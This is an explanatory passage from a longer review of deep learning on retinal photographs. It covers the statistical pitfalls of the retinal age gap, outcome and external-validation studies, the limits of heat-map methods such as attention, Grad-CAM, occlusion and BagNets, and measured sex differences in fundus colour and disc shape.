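A more direct test, used in Google's haemoglobin study, is to add the photograph to a model that already has age, sex and, preferably, the usual risk factors, and measure whether predictions improve. If the photograph reveals only age and sex, adding it won't improve predictions, because the model already has the exact values. Google's two combined rows are an early version of this test with too few cases. Imaging can improve predictions of risk in such a test. Poplin and colleagues cite the example of coronary artery calcium, the hardened deposits that a scan can show in the heart's arteries.

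The C-index is the usual counterpart of the AUC for events that happen at different times. Among pairs of people in which one is known to have had the event before the other, it measures how often the model gave that person the higher risk. Researchers often also report a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether adding a predictor improves the model's fit by more than chance would explain. In a cohort of tens of thousands, a very small improvement can pass this test while barely changing how the model ranks patients.

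### The retinal age gap and its statistical trap

Most recent outcome studies train a network to predict age rather than heart attacks, because heart attacks are rare and everyone has an age. They then examine the network's errors. The retinal age gap is the age a model predicts from the retina minus the person's actual age. A 60-year-old with a predicted age of 64 has a gap of +4 years, which researchers interpret as a possible sign that the person's body has aged faster than usual. A scoping review by Grimbly, Koopowitz and colleagues, *Ageing Biomarkers Derived From Retinal Imaging*, covers 13 articles and reports links between larger gaps and worse outcomes.

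The gap has a statistical problem that comes from the way networks learn. If a photograph could belong to anyone between 60 and 80, and most people in the training data are under 65, a prediction near the lower end keeps the average error small. Networks therefore tend to predict ages that are too high for young people and too low for old people. Suppose the predictions follow this line on average:

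predicted age = 11.4 + 0.8 × actual age

In this example, a 70-year-old gets an average prediction of 67.4, a gap of −2.6 years, and a 45-year-old gets 47.4, a gap of +2.4. The average gap is zero only at age 57. Relative to their actual ages, the younger person's retina appears to have aged five years more than the older person's, though nothing in the example indicates that either is less healthy.

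Published data also show that people with higher retinal age gaps tend to be younger. In *The Association of Retinal age gap with metabolic syndrome and inflammation*, which used 35,918 people from UK Biobank, the mean age was 63.1 in the quarter with the lowest gaps and 49.9 in the quarter with the highest. People with higher gaps were also less likely to have had chronic heart disease or a stroke. Their younger age explains this, so it isn't evidence that an old-looking retina goes with good health. In *Retinal age gap as a predictive biomarker of stroke risk*, which used 35,304 people from the same cohort, the mean age fell from 63.4 in the fifth with the lowest gaps to 49.4 in the fifth with the highest.

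Both sets of figures describe the groups before any adjustment. If the bias follows a straight line, a later analysis can remove it by including actual age as a separate variable. Researchers can also correct the gap itself. They fit a line through the predictions:

predicted age = α × actual age + β

They then calculate:

corrected gap = (predicted age − β) / α − actual age

With α = 0.8 and β = 11.4, the 70-year-old with the typical prediction of 67.4 has a corrected gap of (67.4 − 11.4)/0.8 − 70 = 0. Another 70-year-old with a prediction of 69.4 has a raw gap of −0.6 but a corrected gap of (69.4 − 11.4)/0.8 − 70 = +2.5. The correction makes this person look clearly old for their age instead of slightly young, because most 70-year-olds get lower predictions. Dividing by 0.8 also increases every deviation from the typical prediction by a quarter, so the corrected ages are usually less accurate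 estimates of age.

The correction does not solve a deeper problem, which is that the gap includes every source of prediction error. These may include real differences in ageing, but also blur, the camera and the limits of the network. A perfect age predictor would give everyone a gap of zero, including people with advanced heart disease. So a new model that reduces the error from 3.3 years to 2.8 predicts age better, but its gap is not necessarily a better measure of health.

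### Retinal age and later illness

SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss AI tech helps determine biological age from retina images* (September 2026) reported that an older retina was associated with a higher risk of cardiovascular and respiratory disease, cancer and dementia. The research paper, *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2026), had been published a few weeks earlier. In it, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues further trained RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, to predict age from 130,360 photographs of 71,343 people in UK Biobank. They split the participants into five groups and rotated them so that each person's age was predicted by a model that had not trained on that person. The mean absolute error was 2.85 years and R² was 0.80.

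After correcting the gap as described above, the team followed the participants' health records for about 15 years. The gap was associated with death from any cause and with new cases of cardiovascular disease, stroke, dementia, cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), even after the team adjusted for age, sex, height, ethnicity, education, income, systolic blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status, body mass index, diabetes, blood pressure medication and other factors.

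The links were small. The team reports hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events occur in two groups, of 1.03 to 1.20 for each increase of one standard deviation in the gap (about four years, based on the published figures). If a person's chance of an illness over the whole period was 10%, a ratio of 1.03 would raise it to 10.3%, and a ratio of 1.20 to 11.9%.

Adding the gap significantly improved the C-index for death, stroke and COPD. For overall cardiovascular disease, the likelihood ratio test showed a better fit, but the C-index did not improve significantly. When Trofimova and colleagues removed one variable at a time, the gap was among the five most useful variables for predicting death, stroke, COPD, dementia and cancer. For overall cardiovascular disease, the traditional risk factors mattered much more. They argue that strong predictors such as age leave little room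 for the C-index to rise, even when a new variable is clinically meaningful. Even if they are right, a doctor ranking patients by risk of heart disease would gain little from the gap.

Smoking may also explain part of the results for COPD and death. The models included smoking status, but a person who smoked five cigarettes a day can have the same status as one who smoked forty. Trofimova and colleagues found higher gaps in people who had smoked more over their lives, so the gap could partly reflect the amount smoked. If so, the photograph would still contain information about health, but asking people how much they have smoked might be an easier way to get it.

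An earlier study, *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis*, tested a retinal age measure called eyeAge against a measure of biological age calculated from blood tests. EyeAge still predicted death after adjustment for the blood measure, with a hazard ratio of 1.026, so the two measures do not carry exactly the same information. *A cross population study of retinal aging biomarkers* trained a model on 34,433 healthy people from UK Biobank and three Chinese cohorts, and reports that larger gaps between predicted and actual age were associated with higher risks of death and age-related disease in broader populations.

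### What else can change the gap

Part of the gap reflects things other than ageing. Trofimova and colleagues searched the participants' genomes for variants linked to the gap, and one of the strongest signals was in OCA2, a gene involved in eye pigmentation. They suggest the colour or brightness of the back of the eye may influence the predictions. If so, two equally healthy people of the same age could differ in retinal age because one has a darker retina.

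The model estimated men's retinas to be 0.28 years younger than women's, or 0.16 years younger after adjustment for height (taller people tend to have larger eyes). Women after menopause had gaps 0.60 years higher than women before it, and men fell in between. The team suggests that hormonal changes may affect the retina, but age could also explain some of the difference between the women. Women after menopause are older, and the researchers fitted one correction line to both sexes together, which can remove the overall relationship between gap and age while leaving some of it within each sex. In Rotterdam, women aged 55 and over also had larger gaps than younger women, but the same flaw in the method could have affected that result.

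The health of the people in the training data also matters. *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* used 219,302 training photographs of people with no high blood pressure, diabetes or history of smoking. The absolute error in predicted age was 3.06 years in similar people, 3.46 in people with high blood pressure, 3.55 in people with diabetes and 2.65 in smokers. Because absolute errors have no direction, these figures can't show whether disease made the retinas look older. The errors also exceeded four years in people over 60, so a group with more older people would have a larger error for that reason alone.

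If the training data include sick people, a network can learn signs of disease as signs of age, because disease becomes more common with age. Trofimova and colleagues acknowledge that their gap is probably a mixture of normal ageing and disease. A team at Seoul National University deliberately included both healthy eyes and eyes with diseases of the retina or optic nerve. Nield (2026) covers this work for ScienceAlert in *Your Eyes Could Reveal How Fast You're Aging*. According to Gândul's *Cum ne dezvăluie ochii vârsta biologică reală a organismului*, the researchers trained their model on 29,530 scans from 7,535 people and tested it on 7,416 others, with an average error of 2.5 to 2.7 years.

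In the Seoul data, diabetes was associated with a gap 2.52 years higher, cataract with 1.86 years and current smoking with 0.5 years. A cataract clouds the lens, which lies in front of the retina, and the researchers say that blurrier photographs may account for part of the difference. Because cataracts mostly affect older people, a network could learn to treat blur as a sign of old age and then give a high retinal age to someone whose retina is normal. Blur may also affect other findings, because any illness that makes it harder to take a clear photograph could raise the gap in the same way.

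### Retinal age outside the original cohort

Trofimova and colleagues also applied their model to 4,757 people in the Rotterdam Study, a long-running Dutch cohort. The error rose only to 3.35 years, but the average raw gap was −1.94 years, so participants' retinas looked almost two years too young on average. The researchers mention that the Rotterdam participants were 0.3 years older on average, but with the slope of 0.8 in the earlier example, this would lower the gap by less than a tenth of a year. They also suggest that the camera or its settings may have differed, or that the population may have been healthier, but they cannot tell which is responsible. The test was favourable because they had chosen Rotterdam photographs from a camera similar to UK Biobank's. They examined links with disease only in UK Biobank.

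Accuracy dropped more in a study by Takahiro Ninomiya, Toru Nakazawa and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan. According to HealthDay's *AI Model of Retinal Age Can Predict Clinical Aging* (2026), they trained their model on 50,595 photographs of 27,214 adults without disease. The error was 2.78 years on 7,288 other photographs from disease-free adults, 3.39 years in an outside group of 135 eyes and 8.63 years in another of 4,992 eyes. The university's English announcement, *AI Can Use a Photo of the Eye to Estimate Retinal Age*, gives only an average error of around three years.

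The Japanese announcement, Tohoku University's *1枚の眼底写真から体の年齢を示す「網膜年齢」を推定するAIを開発* (2026), says that the photographs with the 8.63-year error came from AlzEye, a database from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. An existing method had an error of 9.02 years on the same photographs. Guessing the mean age for everyone in Google's EyePACS test group would have given a similar error, but the London patients may have varied more in age, so the model was not necessarily worse than guessing. Its error was still about three times as large as in Japan. The London patients may have differed in ethnic background and eye health, and their photographs may have been taken with different cameras.

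The Japanese team compared people with and without each disease after matching them for age and sex, which avoids the trap described above:

| Disease | Average gap with the disease | Average gap without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | +0.61 years | −0.70 years | 1.31 years |
| Stroke | +0.33 years | −0.42 years | 0.75 years |
| Heart disease | −0.33 years | −0.78 years | 0.45 years |

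All three differences were statistically significant. But people with heart disease had a negative gap on average, meaning their retinas looked younger than their actual age, though by less than those of the people they were matched with. Someone who received a gap of −0.3 from an app would probably take it as good news. The study's design may also partly explain the diabetes result, because the researchers trained the network to predict HbA1c as well as age. This could have made its age predictions more sensitive to signs of blood sugar levels in the retina.

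All of these differences are smaller than the model's average error of 2.78 years, so they describe groups and are of very little use for judging one patient. Individual predictions also vary from model to model. Trofimova and colleagues trained five models in the same way on different parts of UK Biobank, and in the Rotterdam data the models' predictions for the same photograph had an average standard deviation of 0.99 years. That is more than twice the difference that the Japanese team found for heart disease. Such disagreement can at least serve as a warning of larger errors. In the Japanese study's smaller outside group, the error was 2.87 years where its five models agreed closely and 3.91 years where they did not.

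A simple check of reliability is to photograph the same eye twice in one sitting. The person has not aged between the two pictures, so any difference in retinal age is error. Siegfried Wagner presented research from Moorfields and University College London at the Euretina congress in Vienna. In *Studies show strength, limitations of retinal age as biomarker of systemic diseases*, Cimberle and Wagner (2026) describe retinal age as promising but say that current models have limited reliability and need further study.

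The Japanese study compared people at one point in time, so it can't show that a high gap comes before the disease. Tohoku University says the team plans to follow more than 10,000 people for three years to see whether retinal age predicts later cardiovascular disease. At the rate of events in Google's test group, 10,000 people would have about 53 events in that time, half as many as in Google's group. Unless the Japanese participants are at considerably higher risk, the planned study will probably be too small to detect a modest improvement in prediction over age, sex and blood pressure.

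## Heat maps and other tests of where the evidence lies

Researchers usually use heat maps to try to find out which part of a retinal photograph a network's predictions of sex or retinal age depend on. Most claims that a model "looks at" the optic disc or the vessels are based on these maps. The methods for making them measure quite different things, and some maps would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

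### Google's attention maps

Poplin and colleagues used soft attention, which engineers build into a network before training. They cite *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), which applied it to a network that writes captions for pictures. The network first describes each location i in the image with a list of numbers, aᵢ. A small trainable part of the network then gives each location a relevance score, eᵢ, and turns the scores into weights:

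αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e_N)]

Finally, it multiplies each description by its weight and adds up the results:

z = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + α_N a_N

The rest of the network works from z. If three locations have relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the heat map displays these weights as colours. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, interprets each weight as the relative importance of its location. The weights always add up to 1, so even an untrained network has weights to display. The heat map also leaves out the descriptions that the weights multiply. A location with a weight of 0.67 might have almost the same description in men and women, and so do little to distinguish them.

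Google's team made 100 maps for each trait and shuffled all 800 together. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know which trait a map belonged to, ticked the features that each map highlighted. The table gives the percentage of maps on which they agreed that a feature was highlighted.

| Prediction | Vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
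| Current smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

Poplin and colleagues correctly say that the maps for sex primarily highlighted the optic disc, but the maps highlighted the vessels almost as often. The two are hard to separate because the main vessels pass through the disc. The table also has no column for the macula, so it doesn't show how often these maps highlighted it.

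The ratings for vessels range from 98% to 1%, so the doctors were not simply ticking the most obvious structure in every picture. Systolic and diastolic pressure usually rise together, and Google's main network predicted them about equally well (R² of 0.36 and 0.32), so one would expect similar evidence to serve for both. Yet the maps highlighted vessels in 98% of cases for systolic pressure and only 29% for diastolic. The team suggests that the signal for diastolic pressure and body mass index may be spread across the image. Another possibility is that the attention part of the networks for those two traits never learned to favour any location.

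The main problem is that none of these maps came from the networks whose accuracy was published. Poplin and colleagues trained a separate, smaller network for each trait, used it only to make the maps, and describe these networks as less powerful than Inception-v3. They do not report the smaller networks' accuracy in the preprint. If the small network for sex had an AUC of 0.85, its maps would not show what additional information raised the larger network's AUC to 0.97. In the main text, they write that the maps identify regions the algorithm "might have been using", but in the abstract they state without this caution that "our models used distinct aspects of the anatomy" for each prediction.

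### Maps made from gradients

Researchers can draw a gradient map from a finished network, so the map at least belongs to the model whose accuracy they report. The simplest version gives each pixel the value

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's score for a class, such as "female", and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The value is the slope of the score: how fast it would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses slopes too, but there the program changes the weights and leaves the image alone.

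A heat map based on slopes can rank pixels differently from one based on their contributions to the score. Suppose a model calculates its score as 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, and an image has pixel values of 10 and 100. The slopes are 2 and 0.5, so the first pixel appears four times as important. But the first pixel adds 20 to the score and the second adds 50, so a common variant that multiplies each slope by the pixel's value would rank the second pixel higher. The maps differ because one measures how much the score changes per unit change in a pixel, while the other measures how much the pixel adds to the score.

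Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* that plain gradients also produce scattered maps. One remedy is to average the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. Another, called integrated gradients, gradually changes a blank image into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way.

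Medical papers often use Grad-CAM, which works with larger regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. Each kernel in this layer produces a feature map, Aᵏ, which records how strongly the kernel responded in each cell of the grid. The method first averages the slope of the class score yᶜ over all Z cells of a feature map:

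αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps, multiplied by these weights, and replaces negative results with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.4 and −0.5 for "female". In a cell where their values are 5 and 3, the weighted sum is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the cell lights up. In a cell where their values are 1 and 3, the sum is 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the cell stays dark. This dark cell contains strong evidence against "female", but it looks the same on the map as a cell with no evidence.

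The Grad-CAM grid is coarse, typically 14 by 14 cells for the VGG16 network. In a photograph that spans 45 degrees of the retina, each cell is about 3 degrees wide, roughly half the width of the optic disc. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM map by a second map from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that also sets negative slopes to zero as it moves back through the layers. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, has sharp lines along vessels and other edges.

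### Covering part of the image

An occlusion test changes the photograph itself. Researchers cover one patch, run the network again and record the change:

importance of patch i = f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)

To make an occlusion map, researchers cover one patch of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. They repeat this for every patch and colour the map accordingly. Dieck and colleagues made occlusion maps for the prediction of sex. With a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the network has to process the image 197 times, once uncovered and once with each patch covered, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods gave very similar maps on a picture of a cat and a dog.

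Occlusion measures the actual change in the prediction, but the result depends on what replaces the patch. A grey square over the optic disc creates an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the square as well as to the missing disc. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) filled each patch with its own average colour. In a fundus photograph, this would remove the disc's shape and texture but keep its overall colour. If the network relied on that colour, the test would wrongly suggest that the disc did not matter.

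Covering part of an image can also understate that part's importance when other parts support the same prediction. Many networks add up evidence as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Suppose the log-odds for "female" are 0 without any cue, and the disc and the macula each add 3. The total of 6 corresponds to a probability of 0.998. Covering the disc reduces the total to 3 and the probability to 0.953, a fall of less than five percentage points, so the disc seems almost irrelevant. If the disc had been the only cue, covering it would have reduced the probability from 0.953 to 0.5, even though the disc adds the same amount of evidence in both cases.

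Researchers can avoid this trap by measuring the change in log-odds, which is 3 both times. But this does not help if the network responds only to the stronger of two cues instead of adding them. If each cue is worth 3, the log-odds stay at 3 when either one is covered and fall to 0 only when both are. A map made by covering one patch at a time would be blank, even though the network used information present in both places.

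To detect this, researchers can cover several patches separately and then together. If the network simply adds up evidence from separate places, the following equation holds:

f(x) − f(x with all the patches covered) = Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x with patch i covered)]

Brendel and Bethge covered patches making up about a quarter of each image and compared the effect of covering them all at once with the sum of the effects of covering each one alone. They tested several standard networks for ordinary pictures. In VGG-16, the two results largely agreed because parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted very little. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so maps made by covering one patch at a time are probably least reliable for the best models.

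### Networks that add up small patches

Brendel and Bethge also designed a network, called BagNet, for which the equation holds exactly as long as the covered areas are far enough apart. A standard network combines information from across the whole image before it produces a score. A BagNet scores each small patch on its own and then averages the scores:

class score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Here sᵢ is the evidence for the class in patch i. The final step converts the class scores into probabilities. A heat map of the sᵢ values therefore directly shows part of the calculation, while the other methods only estimate what the network did. With patches of only 33 by 33 pixels, the network's top five guesses included the correct class 87.6% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 classes.

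Small patches can also reveal shortcuts. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. Anyone can see the fingers in the highest-scoring patches. Shortcuts are much harder to spot in retinal images, because a person shown a patch of macula with a high score for "female" does not know what to look for.

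*Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues, 2021) describes a BagNet trained to predict sex, mainly on photographs from UK Biobank. It performed about as well as Inception-v3. Most of the evidence came from the optic disc, which mostly favored "male", and the macula, which mostly favored "female".

A model does not need to measure the distance between the disc and the fovea or the overall course of a long vessel to predict sex, though some networks might still do so. A BagNet cannot make these measurements because it ignores where its patches are, yet it predicted sex about as accurately as a network that can.

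The division between male and female evidence is easy to misread. Every retina has both a disc and a macula, so the mere presence of a macula can't be a sign that someone is a woman. Suppose that a network's scores for "female" are made up like this:

| | Macula | Optic disc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical woman | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Typical man | +1 | −2 | −1 |

In both people, the macula counts as evidence for "female" and the disc as evidence for "male". But the network separates them because the woman scores one point higher than the man in each region, so the two regions are equally useful. A heat map of a single photograph shows which sex each place favors and how strongly. To learn which region distinguishes the sexes, researchers have to compare the patch scores of many men and women.

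The finding fits reasonably well with other evidence, including the lower accuracy that Korot and colleagues found in eyes with disease at the fovea. Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that there are local structural differences between the sexes, but say that the exact nature of these differences needs further research. "Structural" may be too strong, since a patch also contains colour, brightness and focus, and a BagNet can use any of them.

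### Maps of eyes with diabetic retinopathy

Delavari and colleagues found a similar division with a different method in their 2025 study of diabetic eyes. They made Guided Grad-CAM maps for both of their networks, which used the VGG16 design. In photographs of women, the maps highlighted mostly the macula and little of the disc. In photographs of men, they highlighted the disc and the vessels that curve above and below the macula.

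The researchers illustrate this with eight photographs and another 32 chosen at random, and say the pattern was consistent across the correctly classified test images. They did not measure how much of each map fell on each region or, as Google's team did, have doctors rate the maps blind. They also left out the photographs the networks misclassified, about a third of the test set.

From this pattern, Delavari and colleagues suggest that women might be at greater risk of macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, and men of proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new vessels grow. The maps are weak evidence for this, because Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of the class it is applied to, and the team applied it to the predicted class. In correctly classified photographs, the maps therefore show evidence for "female" in women and for "male" in men. The hypothetical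 network in the table above treats everyone's eyes in the same way, and the people in that example have no disease, yet the map would still highlight the macula for the typical woman and the disc for the typical man, as the team reports.

A simple check would be to make two maps for every photograph, one for "female" and one for "male". If the "female" map highlights the macula in men's eyes too, the division comes from the method, not from a difference in where men and women show disease.

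In the team's earlier study of healthy eyes, the maps highlighted similar regions in both sexes: the disc, the vessels and sometimes the macula. The team takes this contrast as a sign that the division is connected with retinopathy. The contrast does not establish that, because Ilanchezian and colleagues found a division between disc and macula in UK Biobank, whose participants were relatively healthy. The dataset also cannot show whether one sex is more prone to advanced disease, because the team matched men and women for severity. The team acknowledges that the maps do not identify which features or lesions the networks used, and presents its idea as a hypothesis.

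### Tests of the maps themselves

Guided Grad-CAM maps may also not reflect the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

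Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised every layer. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls both methods "essentially edge detectors".

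The results for other methods depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map as a sensible explanation. But the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all relation to the original. Even Grad-CAM did poorly on one index of visual similarity, by which its maps from randomised networks stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

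*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the test, arguing that the images and the task can distort the comparison between a trained and a random network. On redesigned tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the new version combined several objects, or parts of objects, in one image. This is sensible because almost any map of a picture containing only a bird will show the bird's outline, but if the picture also contains a dog, a map for "bird" should leave out the dog. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network and took the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the maps reflected the model.

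A fundus photograph is closer to the picture with two animals, since it always contains a disc, a macula and vessels. An edge detector would mark the same structures in men and women, so it could not produce the division that Delavari and colleagues describe, which probably comes from their networks. But guided backpropagation may have drawn the fine lines along the vessels only because the photograph has sharp edges there.

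Medical researchers can compare heat maps with signs of disease that doctors have outlined by hand, a test unavailable for most ordinary pictures. Ayhan and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, using a pool of 92,364 fundus photographs, and compared the maps with 81 photographs in which experts had marked four types of lesion, including microaneurysms and haemorrhages. They did the same for OCT scans of macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. They also altered the images according to the maps, then according to the experts' outlines, and compared how the predictions changed.

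The quality of the maps depended heavily on the network design and the mapping method. Guided backpropagation was consistently good, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point for retinal images. The 2018 tests seem to contradict this, but they set a different standard. Microaneurysms and small haemorrhages have sharp edges, so an edge detector would overlap with many of them whether or not the network used them. The experiments with altered images are better evidence because they involve the network's own responses. Still, a map can closely match a doctor's drawing without accurately showing what the model used.

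Two earlier benchmarks used chest X-rays. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) set four tests, on images of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. The maps had to overlap with the marked abnormality, change when the network's weights became random, and stay similar both when the researchers retrained the same type of network and when they trained a different type on the same images. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller study of pneumonia, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*. They found that Grad-CAM was the method most sensitive to randomised weights and labels, and that its maps depended little on the network's design.

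Only some of these tests work for predictions of sex. No doctor can outline the signs of sex in a fundus photograph, so researchers have nothing to compare the maps with, but they can still randomise the weights and retrain the network. Delavari and colleagues did part of this. They found the same pattern in two networks with different initial training, although both were of the same type and learned from the same 2,071 photographs. For diabetic retinopathy, Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) reported that a modified BagNet precisely highlighted the relevant lesions. For sex, researchers could report only that a network highlighted a region such as the macula, without identifying a sign there.

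Even a heat map that passes every available test shows at most a location. *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology*, a doctoral thesis (Ilanchezian, 2025), similarly distinguishes BagNets, which highlight influential regions, from counterfactual images, altered versions of the photograph that show which visual features matter to the prediction.

A map can give more than a location if the model works with named measurements from the start. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) divides the retina into concentric rings, measures the vessels in each ring and classifies the photograph with a weighted sum. The evidence from measurement j for the chosen class over the runner-up is

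δⱼ = (weight for the chosen class − weight for the runner-up) × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the standardised measurement. Adding up the δⱼ within a ring gives that ring's colour on the map. A reader who sees a bright ring can look up which vessel measurements made it bright, which is impossible with a map from a large network such as RETFound. But the researchers had to choose the measurements beforehand. If the colour of the optic disc distinguished the classes, this model would miss it, because it measures only vessels.

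## Measured anatomy and attempts to teach people the difference

Researchers can measure one property of the disc or the vessels in many photographs and compare the averages for men and women. They can then teach people the difference and test whether it helps them tell the sexes apart. Studies of both kinds have found differences, but each is far too small to explain an AUC of 0.97 by itself.

### Colour and shape in 112 eyes

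At Kagoshima University in Japan, Takehiro Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) searched for such differences without a deep network. (A different Yamashita led the review of convolutional networks mentioned earlier.) For *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, they studied the right eyes of 112 healthy volunteers, 76 men and 36 women, with an average age of 25.8. They compared 39 measurements from each photograph, which an expert could make in about ten minutes.

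Seven of the measurements describe shape. They include the ovality of the disc (its shorter diameter divided by its longer one) and the angles at which the main arteries and veins leave the disc on the side towards the temple, where the macula lies. A smaller angle means that the vessel runs closer to the macula. The other 32 describe colour. The team placed eight small circles around the disc and recorded the average red, green and blue values in each, along with the share of red:

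tessellation fundus index = R / (R + G + B)

The table lists some of the clearest differences. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. It was calculated here from the team's published averages and standard deviations.

| Measurement | Men | Women | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, temple side of the disc | 40.3 | 51.9 | 0.95 |
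| Green, temple side of the disc | 91.4 | 105.6 | 0.78 |
| Share of red, temple side of the disc | 0.52 | 0.49 | about 1.0 |
| Angle of the upper artery | 64.2° | 57.8° | 0.55 |
| Ovality of the disc | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

The women's retinas were greener and bluer around the disc, their upper arteries ran closer to the macula, and their discs were more oval. The team then fitted a logistic regression, which kept seven of the measurements:

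log-odds of "male" = constant − 0.018 × green − 0.00057 × blue + 14.9 × share of red + 14.8 × share of red (upper circle) + 0.41 × ovality − 1.13 × curve of the arteries + 0.014 × angle of the upper artery

Anyone can work out what matters in this model by entering the average man's and the average woman's measurements. The man's total is 1.34 higher. Of this, 1.15 comes from the four colour measurements and only 0.19 from the three measurements of shape. (The published constant is −1.27, which would make both of them almost certainly male. A constant of −12.7 gives sensible probabilities of 82% and 55%, so a decimal point has probably slipped. The AUC is unaffected, because everyone gets the same constant.)

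The team tested the model on each volunteer after fitting it to the other 111. The abstract reports a "discrimination accuracy rate" of 77.9%, which some later papers repeat as an accuracy, but the results section shows it is an AUC of 0.779. If the model's scores for men and women followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would correspond to an accuracy of about 71% in a group with equal numbers of each. Always answering "male" would have been right for 68% of these volunteers.

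Blue alone, with an effect size of 0.95, would give an AUC of about 0.75 under the same assumption. So the other measurements added little, presumably because most of them measure the same difference in colour.

### What survives a correction for many tests

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups do not really differ. Researchers usually accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one test in twenty will pass by chance when there is no real difference. With 39 such tests, about two would pass. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, object that the Kagoshima team did not correct for this.

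The objection is fair, but it matters much more for shape than for colour. In the Kagoshima data, 25 of the 39 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, far more than the two expected by chance, although neighbouring circles tend to pass or fail together. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0013. Ten comparisons, all of colour, still pass. The vessel angles (p = 0.01 for the upper artery and 0.017 for the upper vein) and the disc's ovality (p = 0.039) fail.

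The causes of the difference in colour are less certain. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that men have a thinner choroid, so its large vessels show through and make the photograph redder, and that a thicker retina looks greener or bluer. The second explanation works only if women have thicker retinas, at least near the disc. But *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports thinner retinas in women in every part of the macula, even after adjusting for eye length. That study did not measure the area around the disc, so it does not rule out thicker retinas there.

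Eye size is another possibility, since the men's eyes were on average 0.86 mm longer than the women's and the regression did not adjust for this. Almost all the volunteers were short-sighted, which is associated with longer eyes, so the team warns that the results may not hold for older people, other populations or people with normal sight.

### The fundus sex index

The team later applied the method to 1,653 healthy right eyes from people on Kumejima, a small island in the far south-west of Japan, where it had invited everyone aged 40 or over to join the study. The AUC was 0.80. As in the young volunteers, women had greener retinas, more oval discs and vessels closer to the fovea, so the differences in shape are also unlikely to be due to chance.

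In this larger study, the model combined 42 measurements, some of them of the fovea's colour. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, use the model's output as a scale from 0 for the most "masculine" retina to 1 for the most "feminine". Men averaged 0.35 and women 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in both groups. The researchers wanted to know whether the index also measures something within each sex, such as whether taller women have more masculine retinas.

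| Correlation of the index with | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body height | −0.40 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
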